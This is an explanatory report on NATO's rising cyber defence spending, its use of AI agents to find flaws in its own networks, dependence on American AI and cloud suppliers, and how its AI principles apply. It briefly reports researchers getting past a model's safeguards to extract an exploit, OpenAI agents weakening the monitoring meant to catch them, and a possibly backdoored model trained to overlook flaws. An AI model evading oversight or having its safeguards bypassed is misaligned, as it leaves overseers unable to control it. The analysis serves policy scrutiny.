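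This difference in scale suggests that the official used "NATO cyberdefense spending" to mean spending by NATO's own bodies, not by all 32 members together. Even a tenth of one percent of the members' defence budgets would come to about $1.5 billion, and the United States alone surely spends more than that on cyber defence. An amount in the hundreds of millions is too small to be the members' combined spending.

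National spending on cyber defence also counts towards a separate promise that NATO members made at their summit in The Hague in June 2025, to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. The target comprises 3.5% of GDP for core defence and 1.5% for related needs such as civil preparedness, critical infrastructure, innovation and the defence industry. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, has said Spain will not meet it.

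Cyber defence falls under both parts of the 5% target. The Record's *NATO members aim for spending 5% of GDP on defense* (2025) explains that military cyber commands and the protection of operational military networks should count towards the 3.5%, for which NATO has a standard definition. Protecting a power grid or a port from hackers would normally count towards the 1.5%, which has no standard definition. The German think tank Bertelsmann Stiftung called the 1.5% category "conceptually broad, functionally vague, and open to national interpretation", and others worry about creative accounting. A government that spends €50 million replacing a port's control computers might classify the whole sum as cyber defence or as logistics, or count only the security software as cyber defence.

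Early progress towards the pledge suggests the worry is reasonable. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) forecasts that 17 members will meet the 1.5% guideline in 2026, nine years early, but only five will meet the 3.5% guideline. Some governments may really have moved faster on resilience. But governments can also find existing spending on roads, energy and computer systems that fits a broad category much more easily than they can pay for more tanks and soldiers, and relabelling that spending does not make any network safer.

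The sums involved are far larger than NATO's own spending. According to ICDS, European members and Canada plan to spend $634 billion, or 2.53% of their combined GDP. That implies a GDP of about $25 trillion, 1.5% of which would be $376 billion a year.

| Yearly spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| NATO's own cyber defence, if it is in the hundreds of millions | $0.2 billion to $1 billion |
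| NATO's common funding, 2026 | $6 billion |
| 1.5% of GDP for European members and Canada | $376 billion |
| Defence spending by European members and Canada, 2026 | $634 billion |
| Defence spending by the United States, 2026 | $850 billion |

If governments put 1% of that $376 billion into cyber defence, they would spend nearly $4 billion, several times NATO's own budget for it. Most of the money that protects NATO's members from hackers will therefore never pass through the alliance. The security of the hospitals, railways and power companies that its forces rely on will depend on what 32 governments decide.

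How unusual a tenfold rise is depends on when it began. Defence spending by European members and Canada rose by 19.6% in real terms in 2025, according to Hallam, and by 106% between 2014 and 2025. At the 2025 rate, a budget would take about 13 years to grow tenfold. NATO's cyber spending has therefore grown about as fast as these countries' defence spending did in 2025 if the rise is measured from the early 2010s, and far faster if it is measured from 2023.

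### What the AI might cost

OpenAI's token count allows a rough estimate of one part of the spending. NATO used 300 billion tokens in its busiest month. At that rate, it would use 3.6 trillion a year, which would cost $3.6 million at an average price of $1 per million tokens, or $36 million at $10.

Choosing the right average price is difficult because suppliers usually charge different prices for new input, reused input and output. If the agent in the hypothetical 500-step search writes half of the text added at each step, more than 99% of the 150 million tokens it processes are text it is rereading.

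If, for illustration, a million tokens cost $5 for new input, 50 cents for reused input and $30 for output, the search would cost about $85, most of it for rereading, at an average of 57 cents per million tokens. Without the discount for reused input, the same search would cost about $756, or roughly $5 per million. An organisation whose software made poor use of the discount could therefore pay nine times as much as another that used the same models to process the same number of tokens.

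A yearly estimate based on the busiest month is also too high for a typical year. If NATO averaged 67 billion tokens a month, it would use about 800 billion a year instead of 3.6 trillion.

| Assumed average price per million tokens | Yearly cost if every month matched the peak | Yearly cost at 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.57 | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 | $3.6 million | $0.8 million |
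| $5 | $18 million | $4 million |
| $10 | $36 million | $8 million |

NATO's price could fall outside the range in this table. OpenAI and NCIA have not published their contract terms, and a supplier that wants a famous customer may offer a large discount or charge by subscription instead of by token. Specialised security models may also cost more than general ones. The estimate excludes any models that NATO buys from companies other than OpenAI or runs on its own machines.

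Even so, the cost of tokens can hardly explain the tenfold rise. If spending is now $200 million, the lowest figure that fits the reports, it has risen by $180 million. The highest token cost in the table would be 20% of that increase, and the cost at $1 per million tokens would be 2%. If spending is close to $1 billion, those shares would be 4% and 0.4%. Tokens could account for all of the $180 million increase only if NATO used as many every month as in its busiest month and paid an average of $50 per million.

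Dylan Browne says NCIA still has to learn what drives its token costs, and he expects the lessons to help it make "informed procurement decisions", according to Zorz. His remark also suggests that AI was not yet a large, settled part of the budget in November, since an agency already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on tokens would presumably have studied those costs beforehand. OpenAI likewise describes NATO's use of its tools as "early".

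But Browne was also talking about growth. If NATO used ten times as many tokens at an average of $5 per million, the bill at the peak rate would be $180 million a year, equal to the smallest possible rise in spending. Token prices may fall, but an agent that works longer on each problem uses more tokens. Browne therefore has good reason to learn which searches are worth their cost before he signs a larger contract. The useful measure would be the cost per serious flaw repaired, including the time people spend checking false reports.

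### What else the money could buy

The AI search probably accounts for less than half of the tenfold rise in spending, even though the two appear in the same headline and summary. InternetUA reports that NATO is increasing its investment in advanced models, and an AI search costs more than its tokens. NATO also needs isolated copies of its systems on which agents can test attacks, engineers to connect the models to its tools, and experts to check the findings. Fifty people at an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year, nearly three times the token bill at $1 per million tokens. NATO might also have to buy its own computers to run models for classified networks. Together these costs could reach tens of millions of dollars, out of a rise of $180 million or more.

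The published accounts better support a looser connection, in which NATO is spending more and using AI because of the same danger. DiMolfetta and Konkel wrote in their headline that spending rose "as AI threats grow", which means the two happened together but not that either caused the other. InternetUA cites the threat from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as one reason among several for the increase. All four countries had capable hackers long before the current AI models existed. NATO might have increased its budget substantially without any advance in AI, especially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

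None of these accounts divides the money between staff, equipment and software, but most of it probably goes on ordinary defence, because that is expensive. Staffing one desk at the Cyber Security Centre around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people once leave and illness are included. Twenty such desks would need 100 people, who would cost $15 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each, excluding equipment and software. NCIA is also merging its secret networks and building a system to track equipment and patches. Both projects improve security, though NATO may not count all of their cost as cyber defence.

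The list of partners in InternetUA's article also suggests that AI spending is hard to separate from ordinary security spending. Palo Alto Networks is best known for firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network, and ESET for antivirus software, but both now put AI into their products. If NATO renews a firewall contract and the new version uses AI to sort alarms, the whole contract could appear in a budget as investment in AI, although NATO would have bought a firewall anyway.

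NCIA's plans for future purchases are much larger than any likely AI bill. In November the agency aimed to offer companies €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years, according to EconoTimes. That figure covers all of its technology, not only cyber defence, and the opportunities are not yet signed contracts. Still, a $36 million bill for AI tokens would be little more than 2% of the average yearly amount, €1.35 billion.

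### Whether more spending means more security

A larger budget shows that members take the danger seriously, but it is a poor measure of how safe NATO's networks are, because some of the most valuable repairs cost almost nothing. An administrator can change a factory password in minutes, while replacing an old network takes years and tens of millions of euros. Only the replacement noticeably raises spending, but the two repairs are equally valuable if either weakness would have let an intruder reach the same operational plans.

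Spending can also rise because security is getting worse. After a serious break-in an organisation has to pay investigators, rebuild its machines and often hire more staff. Comparing budgets would then make it look better protected than an organisation that had kept attackers out. Higher wages and licence fees also raise spending without improving the service.

A network's safety also depends on how much attackers have to pay. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a model broke into a hardened but undefended network for a median of $168, which suggests that some expensive kinds of attack are becoming cheap. If attackers can now make a hundred attempts for the former price of one, a defender who spends ten times as much may still be in more danger than before, though less than without the extra spending.

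If complete protection is impossible, as Major General Rainer Beck believes, some of the money should go to limiting the damage after an intruder gets in, through backups, spare equipment and practice at working without the usual systems. If NATO suffered three break-ins in each of two years but cut the average interruption from five days to six hours, a count of break-ins would not show the improvement, even though commanders would notice it.

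NATO could report progress in repairing urgent flaws without revealing much to attackers. It could say, for example, that repair time had halved over three years, measured the same way throughout, without publishing the number of days, which attackers could use to plan. The official who described a tenfold rise in spending likewise gave a ratio without the amounts.

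## Reliance on American companies and on Washington's permission

The leading AI models come from American companies, and a larger budget does not guarantee that NATO can use them. In June 2026 a US government order cut off every foreign user of two of these models in a single evening. The government had lifted the order by the time NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but allies were still waiting for access to the more powerful model.

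### Who could use Claude Mythos

The dispute was about Claude Mythos, a series of Anthropic models that can find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. In April Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, which must meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The South Korean news site Digital Today, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA were among them.

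A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few of these partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access then returned in stages.

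| Date in 2026 | Event | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | Neither model |
| 26 June | Washington approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations | Neither model |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the order, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Fable 5 only |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for ENISA |

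It is unclear whether NATO ever used Mythos. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* counts NATO among roughly 200 Glasswing participants. But ENISA was on the same list in June and began testing only around September, so being listed is weak evidence of use. If NATO was using Mythos Preview before the US order, it may have kept access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order did not cover Anthropic's older models and that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, still had the preview a week later.

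The American government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a reason to play the Amazon report down because it wanted its product back on sale. Even if its comparison is right, it weakens only the case for restricting Fable 5. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at this work than all but the most skilled people, which is a serious reason to control who gets it.

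European officials mostly accepted that reason but objected that the order treated allies like everyone else. The European Commission argued that controls on dangerous models should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The timing made this worse, because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. A year earlier, the Trump administration had also published a plan urging allies to build on American technology.

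The administration's public remarks went beyond security. As the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). "Interests" could cover trade or industrial policy as well as hacking. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that President Trump blamed Europe's weak position on its own lack of enterprise.

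NATO was unlikely to settle any of this at its Ankara summit. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which relays reporting by Politico, cites an official who expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, NATO's former cyber policy chief, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

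Access has improved since then. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that by September ENISA also had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI announced its arrangement with NATO. But an insider cited by Techzine said that neither ENISA nor the UK AI Security Institute got Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. Axios reported that the Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again. Under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order of 2 June, the US government may review powerful new models for up to 30 days before their launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August without disclosing its contents, so allies could not tell whether it gave them any priority.

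### Amazon's approval for NATO Restricted data

NATO and its members also depend on American companies for data centres. In September Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the first of the largest cloud companies to be approved to handle information marked NATO Restricted, according to *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* (Kelly, 2026). NATO Restricted is the lowest of NATO's four classification levels, which NATO defines by the harm a leak would do.

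| Marking | Effect of a leak on NATO |
|---|---|
| Cosmic Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |
| NATO Secret | Grave damage |
| NATO Confidential | Damage |
| NATO Restricted | Harm to its interests or effectiveness |

The approval lets member countries and their industry partners handle Restricted information, the lowest classification level, in any AWS region, or group of data centres, on a member's territory. Kelly's article calls this data "highly sensitive", which overstates its sensitivity. There are 15 such regions, seven in mainland Europe, so an ally can keep its data in Europe, although an American company will still run the machines. Portugal had already certified AWS for its own equivalent level, according to AWS, so the main change is that one approval now covers every member. The political conclusion is in the headline of Tucker (2026), *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe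 still needs America*.

It is unknown whether NATO's AI searches run on AWS. DiMolfetta and Konkel reported the searches but did not say where they run. The approval permits members to use AWS but does not require NATO's own headquarters or commands to do so. It also may not cover every AWS product. The Portuguese certificate lists 66 services, and a model offered through AWS would need to be on the equivalent NATO list. A list of unrepaired flaws in NATO's secret network would very probably be classified above Restricted, in which case AWS could not store it under this approval.

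In its tender *RFP-ACT-SACT-26-54 Secure Cloud Service* (2026), NATO asked for a prototype cloud outside its own buildings that could hold data up to NATO Secret. One version would have no physical connection to other networks. The other would use a commercial cloud with "confidential computing", in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the cloud company's administrators cannot read. Bidders must also supply a device that lets NATO control its own encryption keys. These measures would do a lot to keep the supplier from reading NATO's data but little to protect against a shutdown, because a company can switch off a machine without being able to read anything on it.

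### The November conference and losing AI in a crisis

NATO officials have started to discuss that possibility, at least in general terms. On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's announcement, NATO told allies and cybersecurity executives at its annual Cyber Defence Conference that it was concerned about its dependence on commercial infrastructure it does not control. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe said the alliance must be able to withstand disruption to its AI-enabled capabilities, The Brussels Times reported. He wanted preparations to include realistic exercises in setting priorities, sharing information, bringing in extra help and keeping services going.

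His remark could apply to a bombed data centre or a cyberattack as well as to an order from Washington, so it is not evidence of a quarrel with the United States. The harm from a disruption would depend on what the AI is doing. If NATO's agents only search for flaws, it could probably go without them for 18 days, the length of the June order, with little harm, because staff would still have earlier findings to work through. If the same models also sort alarms at the Cyber Security Centre, staff on duty would notice the loss within an hour.

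A realistic exercise would switch the models off without warning in a busy week and count how many urgent flaws staff could still triage and repair. It would also test whether the extra help would be available. NATO wants to work more closely with industry "through peace, crisis, and conflict", but in a conflict, hospitals, banks and 32 governments would be asking the same companies for help.

### Who else sees the list of flaws

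Renting an email service from an American company exposes NATO's messages, but an AI search may expose a list of ways into its networks, which would be worse. In the mail server example, an agent might send the program's code and NATO's settings to a model on the supplier's computers. The reply would describe the flaw and how an outsider could reach it, perhaps with a working exploit. Copies could remain in the supplier's records, in its logs for detecting misuse, and with whichever company hosts the model. A thief who took them could learn about the flaw without searching NATO's systems.

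Suppliers have a good reason to keep customer data. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5 so that it could study and block attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the requests a supplier is most likely to review, such as those for a working exploit, are also the most sensitive.

A 30-day record would always contain the most recently discovered flaws, which NATO is least likely to have fixed. An organisation that found 60 flaws a week would have about 257 of them in the record. If each patch took six weeks, all 257 would still be open. Anthropic's rule does not apply to the OpenAI models that NATO uses.

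The US government might also see the list of flaws, because American law can require a company to hand over data it stores abroad. The United States is a NATO member and its officers use these networks, so it has a legitimate interest in their flaws. But many of the flaws will be in commercial products that other governments also use, and The Next Web reports that American agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence. Those agencies might therefore prefer to keep some flaws secret. Anthropic has also agreed to join an American government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. It has not said that customers' findings would go there, but NATO should want a contract that prohibits this.

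### Ways to reduce the risk, and what they cost

A contract is the protection that sacrifices the least capability. It can forbid the supplier to keep NATO's requests or train models on them, limit which employees may read them, and require prompt warning of a breach. These terms usually don't reduce capability at all, unless the supplier refuses to offer its best model without keeping requests. But a contract cannot override an export order. Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day, regardless of any promises to its customers.

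Isolated hosting protects NATO better. The supplier would install the model in a closed facility that NATO runs, so no request would leave the building, and Washington could not remotely switch off a copy already running in Mons. But the supplier would have to trust NATO with the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they are among the company's most valuable secrets. NATO would also need expensive chips, and it would need American permission for every new version. It would often be using an older model, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of successive OpenAI models showed that a few months can make a large difference.

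Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. NATO could run one on a classified network without asking permission. However, the strongest ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American models. Disconnecting a Chinese model from the internet would stop it sending data to China, but it could still have been trained to overlook certain flaws, and it would be hard to design a test for that. France's Mistral also publishes open-weight models, and it has formed a defence alliance with the German company Helsing.

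Anthropic's account of the June dispute suggests that weaker models are good enough for some of the work. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of those that found the same flaws as Fable 5. These flaws were relatively simple, so the result is little evidence of how well weaker models would find the difficult ones that a skilled attacker would look for. But old passwords and missing updates are also simple flaws, and NATO has plenty of reasons to find those first.

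ENISA has used several suppliers, perhaps partly by accident. The EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. A second model may also find flaws that the first one missed. NATO already has several large technology suppliers, including Google, which is contracted to provide it with a sovereign cloud, according to Computer Weekly. But most of them are subject to the US government. If two American suppliers each had a 10% chance of being barred from serving NATO in a given year, and those risks were independent, NATO would lose both in only 1% of years. If half of each company's risk came from a single decision covering both, the figure would be about 5%. With a second supplier, NATO would also have to protect a second copy of its list of weaknesses.

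NATO could get much of the benefit of an outside model by giving it only part of the work. The model can examine the commercial mail server program without access to the list of NATO machines that run it. That list, the machines' settings and the record of unfixed flaws could stay on NATO's own computers, where staff would use a weaker model to match flaws to machines. Anyone who stole the supplier's records would learn of a flaw in a commercial product, which is still dangerous, but not where NATO was exposed to it. This works badly for software written specially for NATO, because the code itself is sensitive.

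### Is the reliance worth it?

The strongest argument for using American models is that attackers will not wait for European ones. Building a rival to the best of them would take Europe years and a lot of money. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that allies can use every capability that adversaries have if they move first. NATO also gains when others use American models. Anthropic reports that its first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious, and many of the newer partners make software that governments rely on. Washington has a strong interest in protecting NATO's networks because they carry its own military plans.

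That interest makes a long cut-off of NATO unlikely, but allies got no exception in June. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The White House also limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved American firms. Until Congress acts, American developers must expect that the government can suspend their main products with little warning, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Their customers therefore have to expect sudden suspensions too.

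Washington could also use access as leverage without ever withdrawing it. American and European officials were preparing talks in July that would cover frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity, and the Commission felt it necessary to say that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". An ally with no other model is in a weak position in such talks and in negotiations over price. Even a modest alternative would strengthen its position, whether or not the ally ever used it.

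According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), the shutdown has already increased Europe's desire for its own AI. A written American promise to exempt NATO's defenders from future orders, or at least to give them a month's notice, would remove much of the danger with little disadvantage to the United States. Even without that promise, NATO is right to use the best models it can get to find flaws, because a search that stops in a crisis will already have done some good. But it should not rely on those models to repair urgent flaws. For that it needs scanners, trained people and at least one adequate model on its own machines.

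## Where the practice fits in NATO's wider plans for AI

The models that search NATO's networks for weaknesses are subject to rules that the alliance wrote before such models existed. NATO's defence ministers endorsed its first AI strategy in October 2021, and its leaders endorsed a revised one in July 2024. NATO also has other AI projects, several of which are much closer to the battlefield.

### Policy since 2021

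In the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members committed to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to every type of AI, so they cover AI that searches for software flaws as well as AI used in weapons.

In the 2024 revision, NATO kept the principles and said it was vital to start using generative AI (which produces text, images and computer code) as soon as possible. It also wanted more uses of AI within the NATO Enterprise and better facilities for testing them.

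NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, an online guide dated 9 November 2026, lists no AI strategy after that revision. Later decisions mostly concern speed and equipment. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO's leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models", but they did not name the models or their purpose in that sentence. Dylan Browne was probably referring to this statement when he spoke about advanced models at NATO Edge.

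No NATO body has strong powers to enforce the principles. In October 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) described as a forum for members that would help put the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 to start work on a certification standard, but NATO's timeline does not list a finished one. In practice, compliance depends heavily on the bodies that buy and run each system.

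Members may also disagree about how much the principles should slow them down. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that competition with China has led the United States to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. European governments had assumed that the American AI-enabled weapons they bought would comply with the shared principles. Compliance matters less for a tool that reads code than for a weapon, but NATO would still be wise to write the principles into its contracts with American suppliers.

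### The principles applied to a search

When NATO searches its own networks, lawfulness depends mostly on permission, which Daybreak's rules already require. The principle is more restrictive where an agent could follow a link into a member's network. It could also matter for commercial software if the licence forbids customers from taking the program apart to study it.

Accountability is harder to apply, because the 2021 strategy requires "clear human responsibility" but does not specify whose. Suppose an agent searches the invented mail server and reports no flaw, and a month later an attacker gets in with an overlong invitation title. The supplier never promised to find every flaw. The engineer who set the scope may have left out the calendar code, and the official who kept the server running relied on both the supplier and the engineer.

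Some wrong results are unavoidable. Suppose an agent searches 500 programs, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, and finds the flaw in 80 of them. It reports no serious flaw in the other 420, and 20 of those reports, or one in 21, are wrong. It would be unfair to blame an engineer for each of the 20, but an official would be wrong to treat all 420 reports as proof of safety. It would be sensible to hold the engineer responsible for what the agent examined and the official responsible for accepting the remaining risk. For this to work, each report has to state which code and settings the agent searched, which model it used, and the date of the search.

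NATO's Security Accreditation Board already decides whether classified systems are safe enough to operate. NATO has not said whether the board accepts AI searches as evidence. If it does, a search that misses a flaw could help an unsafe system get onto a classified network.

The traceability principle is easy to satisfy when the agent finds a weakness, because a tester can rerun the exploit and watch the server crash. When the agent finds nothing, the only evidence is the record of what it did. NATO therefore needs detailed logs of unsuccessful searches too, and has to protect them, because an attacker could use them to see which parts of its networks nobody has examined.

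Reliability probably takes the most work. AI must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO must keep testing it within those uses for as long as it is in service. An agent that has passed a test on source code would need another test before it explored a live network. A new model would need its own tests, since successive OpenAI models performed so differently on the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network.

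Governability means that people can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. This is hard to ensure with agents, since some of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. A system would not meet the requirement if the agent could disable its off switch.

Bias mitigation matters least when a model reads code, because the 2021 strategy mainly addresses bias based on gender, ethnicity and other personal attributes. But it would matter if NATO used the same agents to look for stolen accounts. A model that had learned to treat logins from certain countries as suspicious would keep flagging innocent staff who work there.

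In practice, the principles of accountability, reliability and governability most constrain NATO's use of AI to search for weaknesses in its own networks. In its 2021 strategy, NATO also promised to carry out a risk or impact assessment before deploying any AI. It has not published one for the vulnerability search.

### The Maven Smart System

On 25 March 2025 NCIA completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, for Allied Command Operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from when the requirement was outlined. Maven brings together data from separate military systems. Its AI helps staff combine intelligence, plan operations and identify targets.

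Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The accreditation board has also cleared it for NATO's classified network. Maven can run any AI model, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta. It has more than 10,000 users, according to *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

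The software can enforce rules that people set for the data. If a member shares a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the image so that it doesn't appear in Maven's targeting displays, where an officer might use it by mistake.

It is less clear how much people will decide in fast combat. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the Maven team's head of AI, told AFCEA that machines must talk directly to one another and "the human can only get involved when they have to". He added that people must keep enough control to change the outcome if a fight is going badly, which is a much weaker commitment than promising that a person will approve every strike.

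*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, a paper from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, lists the relationship between humans and AI in targeting among the major issues of doctrine and policy still to address. It also argues that new technology could raise targeting capacity more than tenfold without more staff. Ten specialists examining 100 targets in an eight-hour day have 48 minutes for each, but with 1,000 targets they would have less than five. At that pace, a person could formally approve every target and still have too little time to notice the AI's mistakes.

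American forces have already worked at about this pace. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, or at least one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working in parallel. This was not a NATO operation, but NATO bought a version of the same system.

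### The sensor and strike network in the east

NATO's most ambitious AI project is the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a plan to link sensors and weapons along its border from Finland to Romania. According to UNITED24 Media's *NATO Prepares High-Tech No Man's Zone on Its Eastern Border*, Brigadier General Thomas Löwin of the German army described a largely unmanned zone that would weaken an attacker before NATO's main forces engaged. Experience in Ukraine helps explain the interest in machines. *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes a Latvian commander who said that no vehicles move between the armies there because "any movement is destroyed".

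*NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaked documents call the network a "Kill Web". It would connect satellites, drones, radar, ground sensors and cameras, and if one part failed, another would take over. In the past, a drone reported a target to headquarters, analysts checked it, and an order to fire went down the chain of command. NATO wants to shorten that process. According to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, the AI would handle the incoming data and the drones' routine work, such as hovering over an area, while a human operator made the decision.

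Much of this is still a plan. In May, NATO intended to pass targeting data between at least two countries by the end of 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). On 4 December, Adamowski (2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*) reported that the project was moving towards an initial ability to counter drones in 2027. Eight countries are in the first group, including Latvia, which hosted trials in October (Teige, 2026, *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*). In July, members also agreed to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone equipment over five years (NATO, 2026).

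### Faster purchases and the cloud

NATO's leaders wanted more quick purchases like that of Maven when they endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) at their summit in The Hague. In most cases, members aim to start using a new product within 24 months of identifying the need for it, including about three months for market research and no more than 12 for testing and integration. Officials make these decisions without AI. They accept more risk in how they buy products, but the six principles still apply.

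A year later, Claudio Palestini, who heads technology adoption in NATO's defence industry division, said that officials sometimes award a contract and then realise that its requirements may be obsolete, AFCEA reported.

Even the faster timetable is too slow for frontier models. If NATO tested a model for 12 months before using it to search for flaws, attackers could be using much better models by the end of the tests. NATO could instead thoroughly assess the isolated test machines and access limits once, then run a shorter set of tests on each new model. This would satisfy the reliability principle better than a year's delay or no testing.

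AI systems also need somewhere to run. In November 2025 Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, told its annual cloud conference: "We must accelerate cloud adoption – or we will fall behind". He called for progress on Project ACE (Allied Software for Cloud and Edge Services), which NATO (2025) expects to make sharing data easier and decisions faster. Edge computing processes data close to the sensor that collects it, for example on a vehicle, instead of sending everything to a distant data centre. People still have to decide which data to share and with whom.

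Leaders said at Ankara that they were still developing a shared "transatlantic warfighting cloud". AWS's approval for NATO Restricted data gives members one commercial option in the meantime. In November, NATO (2026) released a strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite networks, partly to support AI-based command. NATO will eventually have to search many of these new networks for vulnerabilities too.

### Human control and the cost of a mistake

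The programmes differ most in what happens when the AI is wrong.

| Programme | Purpose | A serious error | What a person decides | What NATO has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability search | Find flaws in NATO's own systems | A missed flaw, or damage to a live system | Not disclosed | That it uses AI, but no results |
| Maven | Combine data, plan operations and support targeting | A strike on the wrong target | What to attack, possibly with little time to check | Purchase, approval and number of users |
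| Eastern-flank network | Detect and stop an attack | A strike on the wrong target, or a missed attack | Whether to act on the AI's information | Aims, dates and first countries |
| Cloud and Project ACE | Share data and run software | A leak or an outage | Who may see which data | General aims |

Searching for flaws needs less supervision at each step than targeting does, as long as the AI agents work on copies of the network. A false report wastes a few hours, and staff can restart a test server that an agent has crashed, but nobody can reverse a strike. The agents could search overnight and leave their findings for a person to check in the morning.

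The difference shrinks when the agents search Maven. If they miss a flaw in the code that reads image tags, an intruder might remove the tag that keeps an image out of targeting. A flaw elsewhere might let the intruder change a target's coordinates. The harm a missed flaw can do depends on what the software does, so NATO has good reason to search its targeting systems more thoroughly than its public websites.

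NATO nevertheless discloses more about Maven than about its search for vulnerabilities in its own networks. Publicity can attract users to Maven and may help deter Russia, whereas details of the search would help attackers. But user numbers and approval dates do not show how often Maven's AI makes mistakes, so outsiders cannot judge the accuracy of either system.

NATO's formal position gives machines considerable freedom to act. The governability principle calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" but does not require a person to approve each action. NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems and has promised to align with international guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Those guiding principles keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, but a commander can be responsible for an attack without having examined each target.

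Officials use similarly broad language. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the Maven team, speaks of teams of humans and machines. Neither this description nor the alliance's general statements about human control establish how often a person must intervene in a strike or in a search for flaws.

### More code and connections to search

Each of these programmes gives the defenders more to search. In less than a year, David's team connected 15 systems to Maven. Military users had built almost 50 new applications on it, and David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of 2026.

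If 300 builders each wrote two small programs a year, NATO would have 600 new programs to check annually. One human tester, spending a week on each, would need about eleven and a half years to check them. AI is well suited to this work because NATO should have the source code and can fix flaws itself, whereas it would have to wait for an outside supplier to fix the mail server. But many of the builders are soldiers, not professional programmers, and some will have moved to another post before anyone finds the flaws in their programs.

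The connections also need checking. Linking 15 systems to Maven takes 15 connections, compared with 105 to link them all directly to one another. But an intruder who controlled Maven might reach all 15 systems. Lubecke argues that Maven reduces this danger because it attaches access rules to each piece of data, whereas an older database may show everything to anyone who gets inside. This should limit the damage from one stolen account. But a flaw in the code that enforces the rules could expose data from every connected system, so that code should be among the first to be searched for weaknesses.

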